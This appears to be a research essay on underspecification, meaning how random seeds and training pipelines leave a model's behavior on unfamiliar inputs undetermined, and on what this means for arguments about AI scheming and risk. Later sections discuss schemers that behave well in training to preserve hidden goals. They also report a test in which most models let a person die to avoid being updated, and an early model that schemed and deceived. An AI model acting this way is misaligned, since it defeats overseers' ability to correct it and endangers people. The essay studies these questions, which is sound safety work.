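Researchers rarely vary the seed at the scale of the most capable models, because each run is expensive. *SPICE* (2026), which tests a pre-training method, uses one seed per configuration and cites several recent studies that do the same. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes comparisons of several seeds as rare even for fine-tuning. Most results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which studies an extra stage of training meant to shape a model's motivations, also come from a single model, though the study repeats the fine-tuning five times for one 12-billion-weight model.

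*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a less compute-intensive substitute, measuring how much test scores fluctuate over the last few saved copies of a single run. This helps researchers judge whether a small difference between two models is real. But the copies come from the same run, so they usually share whatever rule it learned, and they give little idea of what another seed would have produced.

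The largest models in the repeated pre-training runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention have 7 billion weights. Madaan and colleagues trained ten of these models with different seeds in 2024 but did not release them. The fine-tuning experiments reach 671 billion weights, but with only two seeds, which can easily miss an uncommon behavior. If one run in 20 learned a harmful rule, there would be about a 90% chance that neither of the two runs learned it.

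None of these experiments repeats the entire training of a frontier model, from pre-training through the final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage could add its own variation, because the model learns from answers it generates at random. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* points out that in this kind of training, different seeds can lead to different answers and therefore different rewards, even with the same training data.

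## Can more data, selection or added constraints remove the ambiguity?

Suppose that a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example the two inputs are equal and the correct answer is their common value. The model then fits the data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. With weights (1, 0) it copies the first input, and with weights (0, 1) it copies the second. On the input (1, 0), which never occurs in training, the first version outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

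More data of the same kind won't help, because both versions would also fit a million further examples. But one labeled example with unequal inputs is enough to determine the weights. If the correct answer for (1, 0) is 1, then w₁ must be 1, and w₂ must be 0 because the weights sum to 1.

Without that example, the result depends on the starting weights. The two inputs are always equal, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between the weights stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and outputs 0.7 on (1, 0). A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5) and outputs 0.5 for the same input.

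### Why one example may not change a network

The example works because the two versions differ in only one way and we know what it is. Two neural networks can differ in many ways, and a developer usually doesn't know which differences matter. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels worked well, but the experimenters already knew that position was the problem.

A network can also fit a new example without changing its general rule. If the model above had a third input that was 0 in all the old examples and 1 in the new one, it could fit the new example by adjusting only that input's weight, w₃, which would leave w₁ and w₂ as ambiguous as before. Large networks have a lot of spare capacity of this kind. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that such networks often keep using a shortcut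 and memorize the few examples that contradict it.

Dilution is another obstacle, because a few informative examples hardly affect the average loss, as with the rare counterexamples to the shortcuts in MNLI.

### Choosing a run by stress test

Developers could instead train a network many times and keep the version that does best on a stress test. This can help with the behavior the test measures, if at least one version behaves well, but it does much less for other behaviors. Among the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained, accuracy on one kind of damaged photograph poorly predicted accuracy on another, though 50 training runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

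The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT-large give a more precise picture. Scores on two versions of the same spelling test, which used different kinds of text, had a correlation of 0.8. For tests of negation and word overlap the correlation was 0.4 to 0.5, and for numerical reasoning and antonyms it was about 0.1 or less. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 runs on one test will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on it. On another test whose correlation with the first is ρ, the expected advantage is

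2.5 · ρ standard deviations.

That is 2 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.8 but only a quarter of one for 0.1.

Weak correlations between tests also make it hard to find a run that does well on all of them. If half of all runs pass each of ten unrelated tests, only about one run in 1,000 will pass all ten. D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers design stress tests around the requirements of each application instead of relying on standard benchmarks.

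The Camelyon17 tumor images show how closely test images may have to match the images a model will be used on. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, the models that did best on images from the fourth hospital were typically not the ones that did best on images from the fifth, though the training data included neither hospital. But accuracy on a held-out 1% of the fifth hospital's images had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the other 99%, which came from the same ten slides.

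### Adding a constraint

If a developer knows that the second input is irrelevant, they can require w₂ = 0, which leaves only the weights (1, 0) without worsening the fit to the training data. A constraint need not reduce held-out accuracy if some model in the near-optimal set already satisfies it. In a structural failure, no model in that set does, so the constraint would reduce held-out accuracy.

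D'Amour and colleagues had found that shifting the recorded time of day changed their kidney-injury model's predictions, and they retrained one network without that input. It scored 0.368 on a measure of how well a model identifies the patients at risk, compared with 0.346 to 0.366 for the fifteen networks that had the input. One run can't show that removing the time improves accuracy, but it suggests that removing it reduces accuracy little, if at all.

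However, the network's internal state still contained information about the time of day. An extra output, trained on that state without affecting it, identified the time with 85% accuracy. Hospitals order blood tests on a schedule, so the test results also indicate the time. Creatinine results, for example, appeared in 3.6% of the records' six-hour periods between midnight and 6 a.m. but in only 0.7% of those between 6 p.m. and midnight. Deleting an input has little effect if other inputs contain nearly the same information. The result doesn't prove that the network's predictions relied on the time, and the test used ordinary records, so it doesn't show how the network would perform at a hospital with a different schedule.

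Developers can also constrain a model by giving it the reason for each label as well as the label. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that models trained this way were always very consistent with each other on test data, while models trained on labels alone became consistent only with large datasets. More data can therefore help when the ordinary examples contain some evidence about the right rule, which they did not in the two-input example. But consistency is useful only if the reasons are correct, since wrong ones could lead every run to the same mistake.

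### Averaging the runs

On familiar inputs, the models in the near-optimal set are about equally good, and averaging their predictions cancels some of their errors. On unfamiliar inputs, some of the models may follow the wrong rule, and the average then includes their answers. For example, averaging the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a model that outputs 0.5 on the input (1, 0), which is wrong whether the correct answer is 1 or 0.

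When D'Amour and colleagues averaged the predictions of their ResNet-50 runs, accuracy improved on ordinary photographs and on the stress tests. But the more the runs varied on a test, the more runs the average needed to beat the best single run. On pixelated photographs, even the average of all 50 runs did not beat it.

This is a demanding comparison, because a developer needs labeled pixelated photographs to find the best run. Without them, averaging is still better than picking a run at random, but it can't correct errors that most runs share, as happened with the reward-model ensembles.

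### Training models to rely on different features

If every seed leads to the same shortcut, retraining with new seeds won't produce an alternative to choose. *Predicting is not Understanding* describes a way to force alternatives by training several models at once and penalizing them for responding to the same features.

The method compares the models' input gradients. An input gradient lists how much a model's output would change if each input, such as a pixel, changed slightly. For the two-input model it is simply (w₁, w₂). Let gᵢ be the gradient of model i at a training example. Training minimizes the average of

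prediction loss + λ₁ · cos²(angle between gᵢ and gⱼ) + λ₂ · ‖gᵢ − proj(gᵢ)‖²

over all examples and models, and over pairs of models for the middle term. That term is zero when two gradients are at right angles, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are. The pair (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) would also satisfy it and still fit the training data, so being different doesn't guarantee that either model follows the intended rule.

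The last term addresses cases where two image models have gradients at right angles but still give the same answer to every natural photograph, which can happen when each model is sensitive to a few isolated pixels. The researchers used unlabeled images to estimate the directions in which natural images vary. In the formula, proj(gᵢ) is the part of the gradient along those directions, and the last term penalizes the remaining part.

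They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four pictures was enough to determine the label. In each of four test sets, only one kind of picture still matched the label. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three rows show the best of eight models on each test.

| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
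|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| With both penalties | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| With penalties, then fine-tuned | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| Trained on data like the test | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |

With ordinary training, all eight models used the digit and ignored the other three pictures, so comparing them would not have revealed the ambiguity. The fine-tuning in the third row dropped the penalties and trained each model only on the parts of the image it was most sensitive to.

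On Camelyon17, the method raised the best model's accuracy at the fifth hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%. Like the figures for the collages, this result assumes a perfect choice among the models, which a developer without labels from that hospital might not be able to make.

### Training models to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) compares the models' answers instead of their gradients. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of cows in grass and camels on sand, which could learn to recognize either the animal or the background. These two rules would give different answers for a picture of a cow in the desert.

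The method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head learns to label the training data correctly. The network also receives unlabeled inputs from the setting where the developer wants to use it, and training pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers to these. It minimizes

Σ prediction loss + λ₁ · Σ mutual information + λ₂ · Σ label imbalance.

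Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another could be using the same feature. The last term discourages a head from giving nearly all the unlabeled inputs the same label.

The developer then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, usually 16 in these experiments, and keeps the head that gets the most right. These labels only have to select a head, so the network can't memorize them or dilute their effect. If a developer labels inputs at random instead, the number needed to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ is at most

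2 · ln(2N/δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads, a difference of 30 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 100 labels, however many weights the network has. Labeling the points of greatest disagreement can take far fewer, and in one experiment a single label was enough.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. They removed all the training images in which bird and background didn't match, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. Choosing between two DivDis heads gave 82.4%, compared with 36.0% for choosing between two independently trained models, which is worse than guessing. With four labels, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128 labeled examples to train the model further.

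The gain was much smaller on a shortcut that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a model can learn to detect the drain. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the curve from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Camelyon17, it reached 90.4% at an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best other method that used unlabeled images.

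DivDis needs unlabeled inputs on which the competing features predict different labels, and enough heads to represent the competing rules. On the collages, two heads did worse than four on every test. A developer can sometimes choose between heads without new labels by looking at which part of a familiar image each head relies on. This resembles using attention patterns to predict which bracket rule a transformer has learned, and it requires someone who can recognize the right feature.

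### Letting uncertainty choose what to label

Labeling is often expensive, so researchers have long looked for ways to select the most useful examples, a field called active learning. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes a family of algorithms, including one from 1994, that request labels only where the rules still consistent with the data disagree. How many labels they need depends on the disagreement coefficient, the largest value of

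P(some two rules with error at most r disagree) / r

for any r above the target error. Both the error and the probability refer to the distribution that supplies the unlabeled examples. If x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout that distribution, all the perfect rules agree on every example in it and the algorithm has nothing to ask. The developer would have to find or construct an input like (1, 0).

Even when the collection contains such inputs, an algorithm may fail to select them. Chew and Wang cite a 2022 study by Tamkin and colleagues which found that asking for labels where a model is uncertain automatically selects examples on which the intended feature and the shortcut disagree. But *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when the two features are strongly correlated, because the model may make confident but wrong predictions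 on the examples it needs.

Both results are possible in the two-input example, if outputs near 0.5 count as uncertain. A model with weights (0.5, 0.5) outputs 0.5 on (1, 0), so the algorithm would select that example for labeling. A model with weights (0, 1) outputs 0, so the algorithm would skip the example even if the correct answer is 1.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues therefore average the uncertainty over all the examples from one source, such as a hospital or a camera, and request labels from the most uncertain source. They tested this on colored digits, where color predicted the label in three sources and the relationship was reversed in the fourth. Their method reached 70% accuracy on the worst group with 106 labels. Sampling all sources equally took 360 labels, choosing the most uncertain individual images took 736, and random selection never reached 70%.

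On Camelyon17, reaching 90% accuracy at the worst of the five hospitals took 66 labels, compared with 464 for equal sampling. But equal sampling reached 70% with 5 labels instead of 21. All five hospitals supplied images for labeling, so the experiment doesn't test performance at a new hospital. The advantage on colored digits shrank when each source contained both relationships.

Chew and Wang change how training uses the new labels. In the first round of their method, the network minimizes

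L_old(w) + L_new(w − η · ∇L_old(w)),

where L_old and L_new are the losses on the old and new examples. The second term measures how well the network would do on the new examples after one more training step, of size η, on the old ones. This favors weights from which learning the old examples also leads to the right answers on the new ones, which is harder to achieve by memorizing. Accuracy on the groups where the shortcut fails improved by up to 29.9% on Waterbirds and 24.0% on a collection of online comments. These are the largest gains over several ways of selecting examples, so typical gains were smaller.

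### What the developer has to know in advance

Training models to disagree takes less foresight than designing a stress test or a constraint, because the developer doesn't have to identify the shortcut beforehand. But it still needs inputs on which the shortcut fails, and someone who can label at least a few of them correctly.

| Remedy | What the developer needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Adding labeled examples | Inputs that separate the possible rules, and their correct labels |
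| Choosing a run by stress test | A list of the behaviors that matter, and a good test for each |
| Adding a constraint | The unintended feature, and any other inputs that reveal it |
| Averaging runs | Grounds for expecting that most runs follow the intended rule |
| Training models to rely on different features | Unlabeled images that show how natural inputs vary, and a way to choose among the models |
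| Training models to disagree | Unlabeled inputs from the new setting, a rough idea of how many rules compete, and a way to choose among the heads |
| Requesting labels by source | Records of where each example came from, and sources that differ in the relevant way |

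## Does divergence between seeds show that training leaves novel behavior unconstrained?

A developer can resolve an ambiguity only with information about where the competing rules differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training leaves an AI's motives ambiguous, and that this becomes dangerous once AI is far more capable than people. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they explain that because there are "many ways to perform well in training", an AI might not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue.

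Their example is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks, bright colors, or, most likely, a mixture of many such things. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behavior if the AI became much smarter or gained more control over its surroundings. In underspecification terms, each mixture belongs to the near-optimal set, and the barn corresponds to the training distribution.

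The claim that training leaves behavior in novel situations unconstrained is stronger than the claim that many outcomes are possible, because some of those outcomes may be much more likely than others. Parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book come close to the stronger claim. In the critical essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes the book's statement that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that these preferences might be chaotic enough for a second attempt at training to produce different ones. Researchers can test this prediction by rerunning training in small systems.

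### Three conclusions from the same runs

Let D be the training data, T the rest of the pipeline (architecture, optimizer and settings) and s the random seed. Together they determine what a trained model does on an unfamiliar test:

behavior = g(D, T, s).

People draw three different conclusions from experiments that vary s.

| Conclusion | What it means |
|---|---|
| The data alone do not fix the behavior | With D unchanged, some change to T or s changes the behavior |
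| The whole pipeline leaves a spread | With D and T unchanged, changing s changes the behavior |
| Almost anything could result | With D and T unchanged, different seeds produce most of the behaviors a model could have, and none is much more likely than the rest |

The data alone do not determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and showing this requires no experiment. A finite set of examples leaves out almost every possible input, so there is always a function that fits the examples and does something absurd elsewhere.

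Retraining with a different seed can show that the pipeline leaves some behavior undetermined. If two runs differ only in the seed s, score equally well on held-out data and behave differently on a stress test, then D and T together did not determine that behavior. This follows deductively from just two runs, provided the difference is too large to be noise.

To conclude from this divergence that almost anything could result, one must also assume that untested behaviors are as open as the ones that varied, and that "open" means nearly unlimited. But models can diverge even if the seed only decides between two rules. About half of the bracket models, for example, ended up close to one of three rules.

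### Are untested behaviors just as open?

The experiments are a poor sample of unfamiliar situations, because researchers designed many of them to distinguish between rules that fit the training data equally well. HANS targets three shortcuts. The bracket test contains only strings for which counting and nesting give different answers. D'Amour and colleagues calculated one of their shifts from the weights of the network whose performance they wanted to worsen. Such tests are a sensible way to find out whether an ambiguity exists, but they greatly overstate how often it would matter. On test sets not designed to distinguish between rules, such as ObjectNet, the true accuracies of typical ImageNet runs differ by about a fifth of a percentage point.

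However, a test can miss an ambiguity that nobody has thought of. Nearly all the maze agents trained on a yellow line made the same choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and they diverged only when the red line was replaced with a green one. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page on the book's website. An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives that usually coincide with helping would both act helpfully in ordinary use, so the difference would show only in edge cases.

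Changing the seed also explores only a small part of what fits the data. All the runs share D and T, and often their pre-trained weights as well. For somebody who doesn't yet know which pipeline a developer will use, the uncertainty about a score has two parts:

total variance = average variance between seeds + variance between the pipelines' averages.

Suppose a developer is equally likely to use ResNet-50 or BiT, and we want to predict accuracy on pixelated photographs. Differences between seeds contribute a variance of about 3 on average, while the 36-point gap between the two pipelines contributes about 320. An experiment that varied only the seed would capture about 1% of the total variance. This example is extreme because the two pipelines don't produce equally good models, as BiT is also more accurate on ordinary photographs.

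Whether this supports the case for unconstrained behavior depends on whether the pipeline is known. Yudkowsky and Soares are forecasting systems that don't exist yet, so they don't know which pipeline will be used. The developer has already chosen one and can measure its effects. A large difference between pipelines is also evidence that T strongly influences behavior, which is evidence against the idea that training hardly constrains it.

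Even a small spread between seeds matters in practice because developers usually deploy one run and give every user a copy of it. If 2% of runs would follow a harmful rule, there is a 2% chance that every copy follows it. This differs from each copy misbehaving 2% of the time, so the average behavior across possible runs gives users little assurance about the one that was deployed.

### What a clean record can rule out

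Suppose a share p of all runs would show some behavior. The chance that n runs all lack it is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Runs, none showing the behavior | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
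| 512 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So even if a behavior never appears in 100 runs, a large experiment by the standards of the field, its rate could still be 3%. The two seeds that researchers could run for the largest fine-tuned models rule out almost nothing about individual rare behaviors. These limits apply when the runs are the only evidence. Someone who understood why a pipeline favors a rule could be much more confident than the table alone would justify.

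When a behavior has appeared once, the data also give a lower limit. Agent-439, with its preference for a white gem over a yellow line, was one such case among 512 maze agents. The ends of the 95% interval for the true rate come from

1 − (1 − p)^512 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.005%,

(1 − p)^512 + 512·p·(1 − p)^511 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 1.1%.

The chance of finding one or more such agents would be only 2.5% at the lower rate, as would the chance of finding one or fewer at the upper rate.

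The interval spans a factor of about 200, and even that understates the uncertainty, because the interval is valid only if someone had decided to look for this behavior before seeing the results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found Agent-439 by searching their measurements for anything unusual. Suppose they would have reported any of 20 kinds of oddity, and each occurs in one run in 5,000. An experiment with 512 runs would then contain at least one of them about 87% of the time. A naive estimate from a single occurrence would put that oddity's rate at one in 512, about ten times the true rate.

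A developer may care less about how often this particular preference appears than about how often training produces strange agents of any kind. Ramanauskas and Şimşek listed ten, or 2% of the total. But they chose how many to list and attributed at least one of the ten to chance, so I wouldn't treat 2% as an estimate of that rate. To test how often Agent-439's behavior occurs, researchers could define it now and then train another 512 agents. If the true rate is one in 512, the new batch has a 63% chance of containing at least one agent that behaves this way.

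### Counting solutions and weighting them

People who infer from differences between seeds that a network could do "almost anything" on unfamiliar inputs often rely on a counting argument. They reason that far more unintended goals than intended ones are compatible with good performance in training, so training will probably produce an unintended one. Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize this kind of argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly address a version that Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. According to this version, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are in this sense "more" schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

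Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. They consider a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 examples right. A function picked at random from these would answer a new problem correctly about one time in 19,999. Such networks do generalize, although the counting argument implies that they should fail on nearly every new problem. It also implies that wider networks, which can represent more functions, should generalize worse, but they usually generalize better.

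The mistake is to give every function the same weight. What matters is

P(behavior) = Σ P(f), summed over the functions f that show the behavior,

where P(f) is the probability that training produces f. A long list of functions can have a tiny total probability.

Belrose and Pope point out that if someone who knows nothing about P(f) gives every possibility equal weight, the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Bertrand's paradox, a famous example, concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely.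 Without knowing how someone picks the chord, we have no reason to prefer one answer, and the same is true of "a random goal".

Ordinary training avoids functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that demonstrates this. The experimenters added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on validation data. The resulting "poisoned" networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training set but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Their weights were often close to those of an ordinary network, which scored 98.5%.

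Counting the possible rules doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one, but retraining with new seeds lets us estimate this from the share of runs that end at each rule. The estimates so far are very uneven. They are also why the parody doesn't answer the original worry. The network's unseen addition problems came from the same source as its training problems. All 100 copies of BERT passed that kind of test, then disagreed about sentences with the subject and object swapped. Training can therefore strongly favor rules that work on data like the training data without determining which of those rules a run will learn.

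Belrose and Pope also mention *Accuracy on the Line*, in which John Miller and colleagues show that performance carries over well even to test sets that look fairly different. The paper found a close relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets for many datasets, but not for the tumor images of Camelyon17.

AviS, a commenter on LessWrong, objects that generalization is an unfair counterexample. Developers use gradient descent because it generalizes well, so its success at generalizing may be weak evidence about properties nobody selected it for. I find this persuasive up to a point. Developers have spent decades discarding methods that fail on held-out data, and they have done nothing comparable for behavior they never measure. But the bracket models' behavior on unfamiliar strings still clustered, even though nobody had selected for that behavior either.

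Carlsmith defends a looser version of the argument. He is unsure which goals training's inductive biases favor, and sees no strong reason to think they favor goals without scheming. Since many of the goals that would earn high reward involve scheming, he thinks people should be worried until they know more. He grants that this isn't especially rigorous. The argument seems a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility of scheming, but it can't support a confident prediction, because if we don't know which goals training favors, we also don't know how likely the bad outcomes are.

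A better count avoids the parody altogether. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two sides of the same coin. Imagine that a network were a file of n bits. A rule that takes k bits to write down leaves the other n − k bits free, so 2^(n−k) different files follow it, and its share of all the files is

2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k).

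Short rules therefore account for most of the files. A table of the 992 sums needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone. If a program for addition needs 1,000 bits, files that add outnumber files that look up the answers by a factor of about 2^13,000. Counting files, unlike counting functions, predicts that the network will learn to add.

In this picture, the frequencies in a seed experiment would measure differences in length between rules. Two rules that each appear in half the runs would be equally long, and a rule that appears once in 512 runs would be about nine bits longer than the usual one. A rule 40 bits longer would appear about once in a trillion runs, more than anyone will ever train. Real training doesn't draw files at random, so this is only an analogy, but it shows why a rule can fit the data perfectly and never appear in any experiment.

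Byrnes doesn't find the corrected count reassuring, because the simplest goal need not be a good one. The goal "be helpful" takes some detail to specify, and a short procedure that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory at the start could end up with almost any goal. Whether training resembles such a procedure is an empirical question about inductive bias.

Gyges extends the criticism to Yudkowsky and Soares, comparing their case to creationist calculations that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. Those calculations fail because evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random. For example, the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar. Developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people wrote, so we can infer little about the minds they will build from the size of the space of possible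 minds.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the size of that space, but it is less fair to Yudkowsky and Soares's full view. The barn example assumes only that several drives would do equally well in training, not that one is drawn at random. Gyges accepts that AI isn't inherently safe and that careless developers could end up with a disastrous system. The essay disputes that disaster is nearly certain, and I think the evidence from seeds supports the essay on that point.

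### The randomized coin

Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, tested the phrase "many ways to perform well in training" against CoinRun in the same comments. He points out that randomizing the coin's position in a couple of percent of levels wasn't guaranteed to teach agents to seek it. Astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted the altered levels, such as heading for coins only in the exact positions where they appeared in training. Davis thinks agents learned to seek coins instead because the strange policies are more complicated.

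Another commenter replied that weighting the possibilities doesn't help, because among the rules that fit the data and that networks tend to learn, the unwanted ones would still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. Davis answered that the same argument would seem to rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in other languages after instruction training in English, all of which exist. Davis added that none of this makes alignment easy or means that humanity will survive.

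Davis illustrates the problem with the bare count by supposing that a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess about its probability of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is between about 0.57 and 0.63. The number of wrong guesses doesn't matter once the evidence has made most of them improbable.

I think the CoinRun result refutes the idea that networks behave arbitrarily on inputs their training data don't cover. Including a few informative levels in training changed behavior across a wide range of new levels, in the way the experimenters hoped. The result doesn't refute the worry that training will instill an unintended goal. Agents behaved consistently both before and after the change, but before it they consistently ran past the coin, and fixing this required knowing which feature to randomize.

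Byrnes gives a different reason why varying the coin's position may not reveal which goal an AI has learned. An AI that understands it is in training and wants to preserve its own goal does best by giving the right answers until training ends, whatever that goal is. Every goal would then lead to the same behavior on every training level, so no arrangement of coins could distinguish between them. Byrnes says this is far beyond the CoinRun agents and is not sure it is a good way to think about current language models. He agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

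This is probably the main point of disagreement between the two sides. If an agent doesn't model its own training, more varied data can remove an ambiguity, and seed experiments help show where it remains. But a schemer would behave well on every test whatever its goal, so reruns that all behaved well would be no evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't by itself justify a number that low. They also argue that inductive bias works against scheming, in part because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. But they give these reasons very briefly, and large language models already respond sharply to small changes in a prompt.

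### What agreement between runs can hide

Divergence between seeds proves that the training pipeline did not fully determine a behavior, and no later experiment can overturn this finding. Agreement is much less conclusive because it may come from the data, from a shared inductive bias or starting point, or from a test too coarse to detect a difference.

Models trained from different seeds can also agree on a rule that nobody intended, so consistency across seeds does not show that a model is safe. Ensembles of reward models agreed in giving high rewards to lists that the preference data did not favor, and the CoinRun agents agreed in going right.

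Divergence between seeds on one behavior shows that training left that behavior unconstrained, but it doesn't show the same for other behaviors. The BERT copies varied enormously on swapped subjects and objects, yet all 100 accepted at least 93% of the overlap pairs where the hypothesis did follow. Divergence therefore supports a firm conclusion about the behavior tested, whereas the claim about novel situations in general needs a conclusion, even if a weak one, about a very broad range of behaviors.

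Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on divergence between seeds. A pipeline that gave every run the same unintended goal would constrain behavior completely and be just as dangerous. Their analogy with evolution is mostly about this kind of shared outcome. They observe that when sperm and egg banks gave people the opportunity to have hundreds of offspring, most people weren't interested. This departure from what evolution "trained" for was widespread enough that someone who had studied human motives could have predicted it.

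*If Anyone Builds It* does include one example that looks more like a split between seeds. An online poll asked people whether they would pay a shady superbeing $1 to have a million children born next year with one of their chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 people, 51.1% said yes and 48.9% said no. The book cautions against taking the poll too seriously, and some people may simply have distrusted the superbeing. People also differ in upbringing and culture, so they are a poor match for runs of a single pipeline.

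The edge cases that *If Anyone Builds It* lists for current AI also suggest shared causes. In a 2025 test, Anthropic placed ten models from several developers in a hypothetical scenario where they could let a person die to avoid being updated. Nine chose to let the person die, or at least acted out that choice. The models came from different pipelines as well as different seeds, so agreement this close would be a strange coincidence if training left novel behavior unconstrained. It is much easier to explain by something the models shared, such as similar training text, or by the way the scenario was set up.

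The same list includes an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and deceived more than any previously tested model. Anthropic reported that the final version was roughly in line with other deployed models, so later training changed the behavior that the tests had exposed. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this training changed only the model's outward behavior and left its underlying drives alone. Comparing seeds can't show whether they are right, because the model would be expected to behave well on the tests that developers know about in either case.

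Failures shared by all runs are easier for a developer to find than rare ones. A shared failure will show up in whichever run the developer tests, and what other people learned from their own runs will apply. A behavior that appears in one run in 500 will almost certainly be absent from published experiments, so the developer has to find it in the model they are about to release.

### From misread photographs to goals

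Most of the evidence on seeds concerns classifiers, while the claim about AI risk concerns the goals of systems that plan and act. The argument from the near-optimal set applies to both, but most errors on a pixelated photograph are failures of ability that a better network would avoid. A system with an unintended goal might be extremely capable, and making it more capable wouldn't correct the goal. The maze agents are therefore closer evidence for the claim about AI risk, though their goals amounted to little more than which colored object to approach.

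Belrose and Pope think that talk of an AI's true goal is misleading. They discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that catches flies. Where small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Fodor considered this a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise inner goal to select. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they were likely to encounter, and training only has to do the same for AIs.

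This removes the puzzle about what the frog "really" wants, but the practical problem remains. Two frogs that behave identically in the pond could still behave differently in front of a screen of moving dots, and underspecification is about this kind of difference on unfamiliar inputs. Belrose and Pope themselves consider it a major open question which learned patterns gain influence in out-of-distribution situations. If goals are only patterns of behavior, then experiments on unfamiliar inputs are more relevant to goals, because there is nothing besides behavior to study.

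A classifier's errors can also shape an agent's behavior. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They think that with a large enough N, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than become ruthless about avoiding lawsuits, perhaps by blackmailing the hospital's administrator.

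Best-of-n selection with reward models works in much the same way, and the errors there depended partly on the seed. So two copies of the hospital system, with classifiers trained from different seeds, might choose different useless plans. I find it plausible that most such plans would be useless and few cunning. This is less clear if the planner could model the people around it and had learned from long experience which plans work, whereas the example assumes a classifier trained only on historical cases.

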